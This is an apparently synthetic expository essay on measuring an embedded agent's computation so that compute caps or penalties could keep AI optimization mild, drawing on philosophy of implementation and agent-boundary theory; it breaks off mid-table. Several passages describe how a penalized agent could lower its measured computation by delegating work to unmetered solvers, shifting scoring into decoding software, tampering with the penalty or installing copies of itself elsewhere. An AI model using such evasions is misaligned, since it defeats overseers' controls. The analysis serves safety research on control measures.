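# Defining and measuring the computation of an agent that is part of its environment

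## Why measure how much an agent thinks

An effort measure is any rule that assigns a number to how much an agent computes in reaching a decision. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program, a delivery planner or a person. Computer scientists measure computation in operations, seconds or memory, among other ways, and usually pick whichever suits the task. Some AI safety researchers have a more difficult use in mind. They hope to keep a powerful AI system from pursuing its goal too hard, either by capping how much it computes or by adding a compute penalty, a term in the agent's objective that lowers its score as its measured computation rises. Both methods depend on the measure, and a capable agent whose score depends on it has a reason to look for ways to make the number small.

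### Mild optimization

Mild optimization means achieving a goal well enough without searching for extreme ways to achieve it slightly better. The usual illustration is an AI whose owner wants a car painted pink. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) lists problems that researchers would have to solve before an AI could do this kind of job without turning everything within its reach into pink cars. The entry *Mild optimization* on the forum LessWrong reduces the task to a single car, which the owner would want the AI to paint and then stop.

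A modest goal does not produce this behaviour by itself. Suppose the AI's utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, gives 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. The AI can never be certain that the first car is pink, since the paint might peel or a camera might show the wrong colour. An agent that maximizes expected utility (the average score over possible outcomes, weighted by probability) prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. So it paints a spare car, then a thousand spare cars, and installs more cameras to check them. As long as there is another plan that uses a little more energy and raises the probability slightly, the agent continues until it has used all the energy it can get. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) gives the parallel case of an AI told to make only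 1,000 paperclips, which uses every resource it has to make sure that there are 1,000 and that its sensors have no faults.

An agent that satisfices, in Herbert Simon's term, accepts any option above a threshold instead of looking for the best one. The threshold rules out plans that are too weak, but not extreme ones. An AI that needs only a 0.95 chance of success may paint one car and stop, but it may equally well adopt a plan with a 0.99999999 chance. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence, and point out that the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible.

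How much this matters depends on how far the written goal departs from what people wanted. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that some gap always remains, because nobody can express human intentions exactly and training never yields a model that satisfies its objective perfectly. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy stops tracking what it stands for once someone optimizes it hard enough. They argue that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization because nobody can locate that point in advance. Their argument assumes that the gap is of a kind that becomes harmful under strong optimization, which they think is the likely default but do not prove for actual systems.

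Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is less favorable to such limits. It considers satisficers and also quantilizers, which are agents that choose at random from, say, the top 1% of their options. It concludes that they would restrict all planning and reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, and that most ways of limiting optimization have yet to be tested in frontier systems. The same objection would apply to a compute penalty. But some limit on deliberation would help a planner with the failure that *The Irrational Machine* (2025) calls optimality compulsion, in which the planner puts off acting while it keeps computing improvements of less than one percent in predicted cost.

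Makers of computer games already set a rough limit on how much a chess program thinks by restricting how many moves ahead it looks, so that people can enjoy playing against it. Taylor and colleagues mention this practice but still describe mild optimization as a wide-open field, partly because it was "not yet clear how to measure optimization". Computation is a natural substitute to measure, since comparing plans requires it. However, the amount of computation doesn't always match the amount of optimization, which causes many of the problems with effort measures.

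### Embedded agents

A penalty on thinking can influence an agent only if something the agent cares about depends on its thinking. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons. He can hold the whole game in his head, and his thinking is not part of the game, so he optimizes the game but never his own brain. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that environment, so she cannot store a full model of it. She is made of the same sort of parts as the rest of it, and she can inspect and alter herself. Emmy is an embedded agent, which is an agent whose thinking is a physical process inside the environment it acts on.

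Much of the standard theory of rational choice describes Alexei. Its purest case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment that fits its observations and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but in the theory its deliberation happens outside the environment and uses no resources.

Megan Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (2022) builds a proposal on this difference. A utility function that scores only states of the game gives Alexei no reason to think less, because his thoughts cannot affect the score. Emmy's thoughts run on a chip, occupy memory and delay her next action, so they are events in her world and her utility function can refer to them. A designer can therefore try to make her score fall as she thinks more. A theorist could penalise Alexei for thinking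 by adding a rule from outside the game, whereas Emmy's penalty is part of her world, where she can weigh it against paint and cars. She can also tamper with it, which is how such penalties fail.

As Kinniment notes, an agent has a reason to limit its thinking even without a compute penalty, because time it spends thinking is time it cannot spend on something else. A compute penalty strengthens that reason. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats this tradeoff as normal for agents, which must keep deciding how much computation, money and human attention to spend on deciding.

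### The ticket machine

Kinniment's toy model shows how penalizing computation could make an agent mild even though it never stops maximizing. In the model, a slot machine sells tickets at a fixed price c. Each ticket carries a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The player may buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the best one. Each ticket stands for a plan, its number for how well that plan would do the task, and the price for the computation needed to evaluate one more plan.

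Suppose the best ticket so far is x. A new ticket beats it with probability 1 − x. When it does, its value lies on average halfway between x and 1, which is an improvement of (1 − x)/2. The expected gain from one more ticket is therefore

(1 − x) × (1 − x)/2 = (1 − x)²/2.

The player should buy while this gain exceeds c, and stop once the best ticket reaches

x = 1 − √(2c).

The buyer only needs to look one ticket ahead. The best ticket so far never gets worse, so the expected gain from buying another never rises. If one more ticket is not worth its price, buying several more is not worth it either.

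At c = 0.02 the threshold is 1 − √0.04 = 0.8. One ticket in five reaches it, so the player buys five tickets on average, for a total of 0.10. The ticket that ends the game is between 0.8 and 1 and averages 0.9, so the average net return is 0.8, the same as the threshold. Mathematicians call this the house-selling problem, in which each offer costs the seller something to obtain. Thomas Ferguson's chapter *Applications. Markov Models* derives the threshold as the expected return from playing optimally, because the seller accepts an offer exactly when it is at least as good as starting again. The same rule is optimal whether or not the seller can go back to an earlier offer.

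| Price per ticket (c) | Stopping threshold | Average tickets bought | Average ticket cashed in | Average net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The player buys 1/√(2c) tickets on average, so a price a hundred times lower leads the player to buy only ten times as many. If the price c is above 0.5, the player does best to buy none.

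An observer who saw only the tickets would take this player for a satisficer with a threshold of 0.8. The final ticket is equally likely to fall anywhere in the top fifth of the range, which is also how a quantilizer with a 20% cut-off would choose. Now suppose that tickets above 0.999 stand for plans that score well by exploiting a mistake in the goal. If tickets are free, the player keeps drawing and eventually gets one of these. At c = 0.02 the player ends up with one once in 200 games, and at c = 0.0002 once in 20. So the price reduces the danger, provided that bad plans are rare among the plans the agent thinks of.

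The model assumes that the player knows the odds, the draws are independent, every draw carries the same penalty, and thinking is measured perfectly. A real agent has to guess whether more thought will be worthwhile, and guessing itself takes thought. A penalty on all computation would also cover the work of carrying out a plan, so it would favour plans that need little computation as well as short searches. Kinniment does not expect a straightforward version of this penalty to produce stable mildness in actual agents, though even a flawed one might be somewhat harder to evade, because it would also limit the agent's search for ways around it.

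### Basic terms and the route planner

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions for turning an input into an output, like the school method for long division. Different algorithms can solve the same problem with very different amounts of computation. To compare them without relying on a particular device, theorists use the Turing machine, an idealized computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of cells, each with room for one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step, the machine uses the current symbol and its own internal state to find a rule in a fixed table. The rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A Turing machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can, given enough steps. Its running time is the number of steps it takes before it halts.

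Engineers who work with neural networks more often count FLOPs. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. The number of FLOPs measures how much work a chip has done, while FLOP/s, or FLOPs per second, measures how fast it works.

A hypothetical route planner schedules a delivery company's vans. It is a neural network with 1 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. For each decision, it scores 1,000 candidate delivery plans, using 10¹² FLOPs per plan. The total, 10¹⁵ FLOPs, takes 10 seconds on a 700-watt chip that delivers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Training took 10²¹ FLOPs, as much as a million decisions. The planner may also call a remote solver, which runs on someone else's machines and uses 10¹⁸ FLOPs per problem, as much as a thousand decisions.

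Suppose a planner considers candidate plans whose scores are uniform between 0 and 1. With a penalty of 0.02 per candidate, it would stop after five on average and use 5 × 10¹² FLOPs. For the average to reach 1,000 candidates, the penalty would have to fall to 5 × 10⁻⁷. This calculation is easy because someone has already chosen the candidate as the unit of thought. A designer who wants to penalize thinking in general has no such unit to start from.

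### What a measure has to do

A measure that a designer could charge by has to meet five requirements.

1. The definition settles whose computation counts. When the route planner calls the remote solver, somebody has to decide whether those 10¹⁸ FLOPs go on the planner's bill. Kinniment finds it very hard to hold an agent responsible for thinking that it delegates, or that its successors do, without also holding it responsible for all future human thinking. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares press the same worry in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, an online supplement to their 2025 book: a very lazy person might still build a hard-working servant.

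2. The measure survives a change of hardware. On a chip twice as fast, the planner scores the same 1,000 candidates and picks the same plan in 5 seconds. A measure that halves in this case has recorded a fact about the chip.

3. The measure handles better algorithms. Suppose an engineer finds a way to score each candidate with a tenth of the operations. Either the planner now thinks less, or it does the same thinking more efficiently, and a usable measure needs a defensible answer. The choice has practical effects, because a cap of 10¹⁵ FLOPs that used to allow 1,000 candidates now allows 10,000.

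4. The measure tracks how strongly the agent optimizes. A planner could spend 10¹⁵ FLOPs on drawing a detailed map and then take the first route it tried. A well-trained network could produce an excellent plan in one pass, because most of the search took place during training. If the measure is high for the map-drawer and low for the trained network, a penalty falls on the wrong one.

5. The agent cannot lower the measure cheaply without thinking less. A scientist who studies the planner can live with a measure that fails here, since the planner gains nothing by a low reading. Under a penalty it does gain, and moving work to a machine that nobody meters could cost it far less than giving up the search.

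Requiring the measure to be independent of hardware is hard to reconcile with measuring a physical process. Abstract steps are the same on every chip, but an embedded agent consists of currents and voltages, so someone has to decide which physical events are steps before counting them.

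## When a physical system counts as computing

An abstract computation consists of a set of states and a rule that determines which state follows which. A physical system also passes through states, which a physicist might describe by voltages, temperatures or the positions of atoms. To check whether the system implements, or performs, the computation, an observer needs a decoding map, a rule that assigns states of the computation to physical states. In an electronic chip, the map might assign 1 to a voltage near 5 volts and 0 to a voltage near 0 volts.

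The simplest theory of implementation requires only a map from the system's physical states to the computation's abstract states. Whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to some abstract state, its next physical state must map to that abstract state's successor. Philosophers call this the simple mapping account, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) treats it as the starting point for more demanding theories. The account explains why a silicon chip and a machine made of brass cogs can run the same program, but it has the unwanted consequence that a rock can run it too.

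### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for this conclusion in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. It concerns finite-state automata, abstract machines with a limited number of states and a table that lists which state follows each one. For example, an automaton might have two states, A and B, where A leads to B and B leads back to A. Over four steps, it runs A, B, A, B. The version of the argument below is close to the one in Sprevak's *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (2012).

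1. Leave a rock alone for four minutes. It looks unchanged, but its atoms vibrate, and light and gravity from outside keep disturbing it. Putnam argues that it therefore never returns to exactly the same total physical state.
2. Let s1 be the collection of all the exact states that the rock passes through in the first minute, and let s2, s3 and s4 be the collections for the next three minutes. Since no exact state recurs, the collections do not overlap.
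3. Group s1 with s3, and s2 with s4. The rock is in the first group, then the second, then the first, then the second.
4. Let the decoding map read the first group as A and the second as B. The rock now goes through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does.

The same method works for any automaton without inputs. For one that runs A, B, C, A, the map assigns s1 and s4 to A, s2 to B and s3 to C. For a longer run, we divide the four minutes into more pieces. Putnam assumes that physical change is continuous, so the pieces can be as short as we like. Someone could divide the period into 10¹⁵ pieces and count the rock as performing as many steps as the route planner performs FLOPs in a decision. If a mapping alone is enough for computation, an effort measure can give a rock any value.

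Sprevak points out that ordinary computers also have states like "in s1 or s3", since the same computational state can consist of different electrical signals in different places. This counts against the objection that such states are artificial. Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed that the physical states in a group must at least resemble one another, which would exclude Putnam's groups if someone could define the resemblance.

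John Searle argued that an ordinary wall contains so many moving atoms, more than 10²⁵, that some pattern in their motion must match the structure of the word processor WordStar. He concluded that whether something computes depends on how an observer interprets it. Searle did not identify the matching pattern, so his argument is looser than Putnam's, which includes a method for constructing one.

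### Chalmers's reply

Putnam's map describes only what the rock happened to do. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that an automaton's table also specifies what the machine would do. If it were in state A, it would go to B, however it had reached A. The table may also include states that never occur in a particular run, and a real implementation needs physical counterparts for those too. The temperature of a rock warming in the morning sun, for example, can be read degree by degree as 0, 1, 0, 1, which is what a NOT gate produces when its output feeds back into its input. But at the same temperature in the evening the rock would cool, so the transition depends on the time of day.

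This requirement excludes Putnam's original construction, but Chalmers found it easy to satisfy. Suppose the rock contains a clock (any part that reliably runs through a series of states) and a dial (any part that stays in whichever position someone sets). The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the unused dial positions provide physical counterparts for the states that did not occur. Any system with a suitable clock and dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no inputs.

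Adding inputs and outputs makes the test harder to pass, since a rock has no input device. Yet a system that has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs still implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. Chalmers describes two machines. The first prints 0 whatever number it receives. The second runs a long calculation to test whether the number is prime, but prints 0 at each step and again at the end, whatever the result. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the first machine counts as implementing the second. The second also implements the first, because a map can treat all its internal states as a single state. Under these rules, a designer who penalises computation could justify either a small or a large penalty for either machine.

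Chalmers therefore added a requirement about parts. He uses what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of components, like the cells on a Turing machine's tape. Each component changes according to its own rule. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require for every combination of their states, including combinations that never occurred. A rock with a clock and a dial does not meet this requirement, because its regions do not depend on one another in the right way. Very few physical systems implement any given complex automaton.

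Some false implementations remain. If every part of a system recorded the previous state of every other part, one could again construct a map to fit any rules. With three parts, such a system would triple in size at every step and reach about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps, so it will never occur in practice. Chalmers would still like to exclude it, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open. The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict, because computers with virtual memory move data between physical locations.

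Sprevak argues that Chalmers's account does not block the triviality arguments and is less general than it appears. For instance, a Turing machine separates the data on its tape from the control states in its head, but this division disappears when the machine is rewritten as a single list of components. Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that the theories designed to escape Putnam's conclusion are still consistent with a weaker version of it. Curtis-Trudel writes in *Computation in Context* that none of the many proposed restrictions has emerged as a clear winner.

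Even a perfect reply to Putnam would leave a problem for measurement, because true descriptions of the same system can contain very different numbers of steps. Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several computations at once, depending on which part an observer considers and in how much detail. He sees no harm in this, since each description is still objectively true or false. But the level of detail affects the count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of describing a brain or a galaxy as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update according to the states of their neighbours. In a three-dimensional grid, halving both the width of the cells and the time between updates multiplies the number of updates needed to cover the same events by 16.

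### Functions and users

Some computational models specify physical states, which leaves less freedom to interpret a system as implementing them. Rescorla's *A Theory of Computational Implementation* describes an elevator controller with four states, each combining a door position (open or closed) with a floor (first or second). Only a system with a door that opens and closes can implement it. A sorting algorithm has no such physical content, so it needs some other restriction on what counts as implementing it.

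Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account restricts computation to systems whose parts have functions, as the organs of the digestive system do. A mechanism computes if its function is to process something, such as strings of digits, by a rule that depends only on differences between portions of what it processes and not on the physical material. A rock does not compute, because its parts have no functions. On this account, a calculator that prints 5 for 2 + 2 has malfunctioned, whereas on a purely causal theory it has correctly computed a different mathematical function.

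Piccinini's account suggests that an effort measure should count the events that a device's parts exist to produce. On a chip, these would include transistor switching but not the random motion of atoms in the casing. Such a measure could miss computation done with something that nobody built for computing. If an agent found a way to do arithmetic with a building's heating system, the measure would leave out that work unless the new use gave the pipes a new function.

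*When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2014) argues instead that a physical system computes when something uses it to find the result of an abstract problem. The user encodes the problem in the system's physical state, lets the system evolve and decodes the result. The user could be a student with a calculator, but it need not be human or conscious, and a computer program could use the calculator in the same way. The user must also have a tested theory of the device and a map between its physical states and abstract states that works for new problems. Putnam's rock does not count as computing because whoever constructs the map must already know the sequence of states that the rock is supposed to compute, so the rock cannot be used to predict anything.

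Horsman and colleagues accept that a device is not computing if its user disappears before decoding the result, even though the physical process is the same. They compare it to an Egyptian inscription in the years when nobody could read hieroglyphs, which had the potential to communicate but did not. Suppose the route planner runs for its usual 10 seconds and a crash erases the plan before anything reads it. The chip has performed 10¹⁵ FLOPs and used 7,000 joules, but on this account it has not computed anything. A compute penalty based on this account would ignore the run, so an agent could avoid the penalty whenever it discarded the answer.

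### Work hidden in the decoding map

Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, give a formal condition for implementation, which they call emulation. Let y be a state of the abstract machine. An encoding φ assigns to y a set φ(y) of physical states, and the sets for different abstract states do not overlap. The decoding map is φ in reverse. Let g(t, t′, y) be the state that y turns into between times t and t′ under the machine's rules, and let f be the physical evolution over the same period. The physical system emulates the machine if, for every y and every such pair of times,

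f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y)).

In words, every physical state that encodes y must evolve into one that encodes the state that follows y in the computation. For a NOT gate, φ(1) contains every physical state of the gate with a voltage near 5 volts, whatever its atoms are doing. The condition holds if, by the next step, every state in φ(1) has evolved to one near 0 volts and every state in φ(0) to one near 5 volts.

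Because the condition covers every abstract state, it includes starting points that never occur in practice, as Chalmers wanted. But it does not select a single computation. Wolpert and Korbel instead ask for the set of all computations that a system emulates, which is often infinite. For example, a universal computer takes a program and some data as input. An observer who considers only starting states that contain one particular program can treat the computer as a machine for running that program, and another observer can do the same with a different program.

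The condition also places no limit on how complicated φ is. The encoding can even solve the problem and write the answer into the initial physical state, so the physical system does not have to change. The decoding map can also solve the problem instead. Jack Copeland similarly objected that in Putnam's argument, the person who draws up the map does the computing that the computer is supposed to do.

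Wolpert and Korbel observe that people who discuss physical computation nearly always rule this out but seldom state the rule. They propose to enforce it by limiting the time or memory a Turing machine would need to compute the two maps. A natural choice is polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This limit also has a practical justification, since if encoding or decoding were slower, nobody could set up a large problem or read its answer in a reasonable time.

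They note that the limit may be too strict for very hard computations. If the abstract machine can do more than polynomial time allows, it may be reasonable to let the maps be equally powerful, which the limit forbids. They suggest instead allowing any map that a Turing machine can convert, in polynomial time, into a case of the computation itself.

For measuring effort, though, a polynomial-time limit on the decoding map is far too loose. Selection sort takes a number of steps proportional to n² to sort n numbers, while merge sort takes a number proportional to n log n. For a million numbers, that is roughly 10¹² steps against 2 × 10⁷. Curtis-Trudel uses these methods to show that if a laptop implemented every algorithm at once, nobody could explain its speed by the method it uses. Both methods run in polynomial time, so a decoding map within the limit could sort the whole list by itself,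 and the laptop would count as having sorted it after doing nothing. An effort measure needs either a limit well below the number of steps the task takes or a total that includes the maps' own steps.

This could happen with the route planner. Normally it scores 1,000 candidate plans and sends the number of the best one to a screen at the depot. Another version sends all 1,000 plans unscored, and the screen's software scores them and displays the best one. A third version splits the scoring equally between the planner and the screen's software.

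| What the planner sends | FLOPs in the planner | FLOPs to decode a single plan |
|---|---|---|
| The number of the best plan | 10¹⁵ | Almost none |
| The best of 500 plans with its score, and 500 unscored plans | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| All 1,000 plans, unscored | Almost none | 10¹⁵ |

The depot receives the same plan in each case. Someone who treats the screen's software as only a way of reading the output would conclude that the last planner chose as well as the first with almost no computation. Measuring the decoding as well would avoid this mistake, because the total is about 10¹⁵ FLOPs in every row. Whether the software is part of the agent depends on where the agent ends.

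Some changes of map leave the amount of computation the same. Curtis-Trudel describes a circuit that outputs 5 volts only when both its inputs are at 5 volts. If 5 volts means 1, the circuit computes AND, and if 5 volts means 0, it computes OR. Swapping the labels throughout a chip would change what it computes but not the number of gates or steps. The amount of computation changes when a new map splits or merges steps, or when applying the map carries out part of the computation.

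### Chips, brains and cells

Engineers choose the decoding map for a chip before they build it, so nobody can adjust the map afterwards to fit a result. In present-day digital circuits, a voltage near 0 counts as low and one around 2 or 3 volts counts as high, and voltages well outside these ranges have no meaning. The same map applies to every program and input, and reading a voltage takes almost no computation. An overseer can therefore count FLOPs on the route planner's chip without an agreed philosophical theory of implementation. Comparing this count with one from a different kind of machine is harder, because one machine may need many steps to simulate a single step of the other.

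Wolpert and Korbel call such devices constructed computers and contrast them with systems that nobody built to compute, such as brains, insect colonies and single cells. Biologists describe gene networks as logic circuits, and even the ribosome, which translates RNA into chains of amino acids, as a simple computer. No designer has supplied a map for these systems, so researchers have to infer one. Some neuroscientists assume that a brain performs a task, such as storing a memory, as well as possible, and work out from its activity how it does so. This requires knowing the brain's goal, and nobody knows the goals of most natural systems. Researchers also can't identify a computation from behaviour alone, because different computations can produce the same behaviour. Any count of a brain's operations depends on whether an operation is defined as a nerve impulse, a change at a single synapse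 or something smaller.

It might be easier to measure how much a natural system computes than to identify what it computes, and Wolpert and Korbel list this among the open problems. One measure they suggest is how far back a system's past states still carry information about its present state. This requires no decoding map, but an accurate clock would score extremely high, because its reading a year ago is enough to work out its reading now.

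A trained neural network on a chip shares features with both groups. Engineers fixed the map from the chip's physical states to its arithmetic in advance, so the network's FLOPs are easy to count. But its parameters came from training, and nobody designed a map from its internal numbers to the alternatives it considers. The route planner's designers can count 1,000 candidates because they wrote the loop that feeds them to the network. If the network has learned to compare further routes internally while it scores a single candidate, counting those routes would require the kind of inference neuroscientists make about a brain.

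## Which computation belongs to the agent

Engineers can count the operations on a chip, but measuring an agent's effort also requires an agent boundary, which separates the processes treated as part of the agent from those treated as part of its environment. The screen and controller mark this boundary for Alexei, who plays a video game, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent like Emmy has no such well-defined inputs and outputs.

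A large environment may also contain copies of the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots that run the same code and have had the same experiences. Either robot may think it controls both or only one, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself. The choice of boundary also affects how much computation is attributed to an agent. If two depots run identical route planners on identical orders, an overseer could attribute 10¹⁵ FLOPs to each planner, or treat them as one agent that has used 2 × 10¹⁵.

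### Agents that the environment runs

Many formal models avoid the problem by giving the agent its own computer. For example, in bounded optimality, Stuart Russell's definition of the best program for a given machine, the agent gets a fixed amount of computing time between actions. One could measure such an agent's effort just by counting the steps it uses.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the separate computer in two stages. They begin by moving the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then alter them, while an outside device still does the agent's computing. Then they remove the outside device, so that the environment runs the agent by the same laws as everything else. The value of such an agent is

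V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

Here πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the environment at time t, and the sum runs over every possible πₜ. The probability of each is given by ρ, u is the utility, and γₜ is the weight given to time t. The designers choose only the initial program π₁, which has a maximum length. The equation has no limit on thinking time because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets.

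Orseau and Ring illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside the square, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may come in from outside and destroy the heart, so a good initial program has to avoid them.

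Once the square starts to interact with its surroundings, the boundary between them may "quickly blur or disappear". The agent may even drift away from its original cells. Orseau and Ring list the boundary's location among the questions their framework lets us discuss, but they do not answer it. Every cell in the grid updates at every step, and the equation does not specify which updates count as the agent's thinking.

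### A boundary made of cells

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) defines a boundary for agents that are part of their environment. The environments it considers are universal, meaning they can run any algorithm, and local, meaning each cell's next state depends only on a finite set of cells, by the same rule everywhere. The Game of Life has both properties. An agent is a finite set of cells that store its internal state, together with some input cells and output cells. Its boundary is the cells outside the set that help determine the set's next state.

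For a single cell in the Game of Life, the boundary is its 8 neighbours. To predict the cell two steps ahead, an observer needs the 24 nearest cells, because the neighbours also change after the first step. For a 10 by 10 square, the boundary is a ring of 44 cells for one step and a band of 96 cells for two.

Let Θ be the agent's internal cells, X its input cells and bᵏ(Θ) the boundary for k steps. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if there is some k for which

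bᵏ(Θ) = X,

the set of cells is equivalent to an ordinary agent with a memory, which receives observations and chooses actions in an environment that it can only partly observe. In words, everything outside that can affect the agent's internal state over k steps must be in its input cells.

We can use this condition to check a proposed boundary, but not to choose one. Any finite set of cells in a local environment, even an empty patch of the grid, has a boundary. If the physical world is local in the same way, an engineer could draw a boundary around the route planner's chip, the building that houses it or the entire delivery company. A moving agent can also leave a fixed set of cells. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so one that starts inside the 10-by-10 square and meets no obstacle will leave it within 40 steps.

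Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an embedded agent's capacity is at most the number of its internal states. A square of 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, so it cannot produce behaviour that takes more steps than that to repeat. This limit depends on the agent's size, not on how much it computes. A 100-cell square containing only a two-by-two block of live cells, which never changes if left alone, has the same limit as one whose cells change at every step. A route planner that stores only the best plan so far needs no more memory to score a million candidates than to score 1,000, although it uses 10¹⁸ FLOPs instead of 10¹⁵. Even counting steps would require choosing between the agent's steps and the environment's, because the environment may need several steps to carry out one of the agent's.

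### Is the boundary arbitrary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a reference frame, which consists of four commitments by an observer: where the system's boundary is, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. For instance, an observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C has that temperature as its goal. Rejecting that description requires a further principle about goals.

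The number of operations an agent performs depends mainly on where we draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. Abel and colleagues cite the physicist Niels Bohr, who observed that a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. In another example, which they take from the computer scientist Nan Jiang, a learning algorithm uses a neural network, and the agent could include all of the network's layers or only the last few. If all the route planner's layers perform the same number of operations, drawing the boundary around only the last tenth of them reduces the count from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁴ FLOPs.

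The examples Abel and colleagues give show that someone has to choose a frame, but they don't support the claim that the choice is arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A parked car travels around the sun at about 30 kilometres per second, yet the police can enforce a speed limit because everyone measures speed relative to the road. Measuring it this way is a convention, and there are good reasons for it.

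Effort measures can have conventions of this kind. A compute penalty is meant to limit the search for plans, so designers have a reason to reject a boundary that leaves out nine-tenths of the scoring. Once they have fixed a boundary, the number of FLOPs inside it is a fact, and they can miscount it. Abel and colleagues leave room for such reasons, since they treat the principles for choosing a frame as an open question. They suggest one principle might be to prefer the frame that best predicts or explains a system's behaviour.

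The comparison with speed is limited because an agent may be able to lower its measured computation by moving some of it across the boundary, without doing any less, while a driver has to slow down relative to the road to get a lower reading. A convention that works well for describing an agent may therefore work badly for penalizing its use of computation.

### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) is the main attempt to find agents by experiment. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

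Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

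The experimenter swaps the two probabilities for the cheese and lets the mouse learn about the change. Choosing right would now succeed with probability only 0.3, so the mouse switches to the left. Next, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, so the mouse has no reason to respond to where the cheese is. The method classifies the mouse's choice as a decision because the choice responds to the cheese only when it can affect the outcome. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a series of such experiments identifies every decision and the goal it serves. The method then groups decisions that serve the same goal into one agent.

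Under this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat and its design process together are an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. Similarly, a trained network with frozen parameters is generally not an agent, while the process that trained it is. The boundary around the route planner might therefore have to include its training, which used a million times as many FLOPs as a single decision.

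The method could also place the remote solver inside or outside the agent, depending on the solver's goal. It merges agents that share a goal, such as a person and a robot that assists them, although Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake and hope to correct it. The method would therefore treat the solver and the planner as one agent if the solver, like the planner, adapts its answers to minimize the company's delivery costs, but as separate agents if the solver adapts them to increase its owner's profits.

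Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If a decision is missing from the model, the method labels that decision's direct effects as decisions. They also describe a learning system with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the reward for each one. They accept both a detailed model with two agents and a coarser model with one agent as accurate. So the experimenter still has to choose the variables, though others can then repeat the experiments and check the result. The method also does not identify which operations went into a decision. For example, it represents the mouse's choice as a single variable, however long the mouse thought about it.

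*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) proposes a speculative theory in which the agent is the smallest system that maximizes certain physical efficiencies, including the goal-directed work it produces per unit of information it irreversibly processes. This seems a poor basis for a compute penalty, because leaving a wasteful search outside the agent's boundary could make the agent look more efficient.

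### Four counting rules

The choice of boundary matters most when an agent gets something else to compute for it. Suppose the route planner scores its usual 1,000 candidates and also sends one problem to the remote solver. In a second case, it doesn't call the solver, but uses its 10¹⁵ FLOPs to make a plan that includes installing a copy of itself on a rented machine. The copy later uses 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The table compares four rules for counting the planner's computation.

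| What counts | FLOPs when the planner calls the solver | FLOPs when the planner installs a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything inside a physical region, here the planner's chip | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
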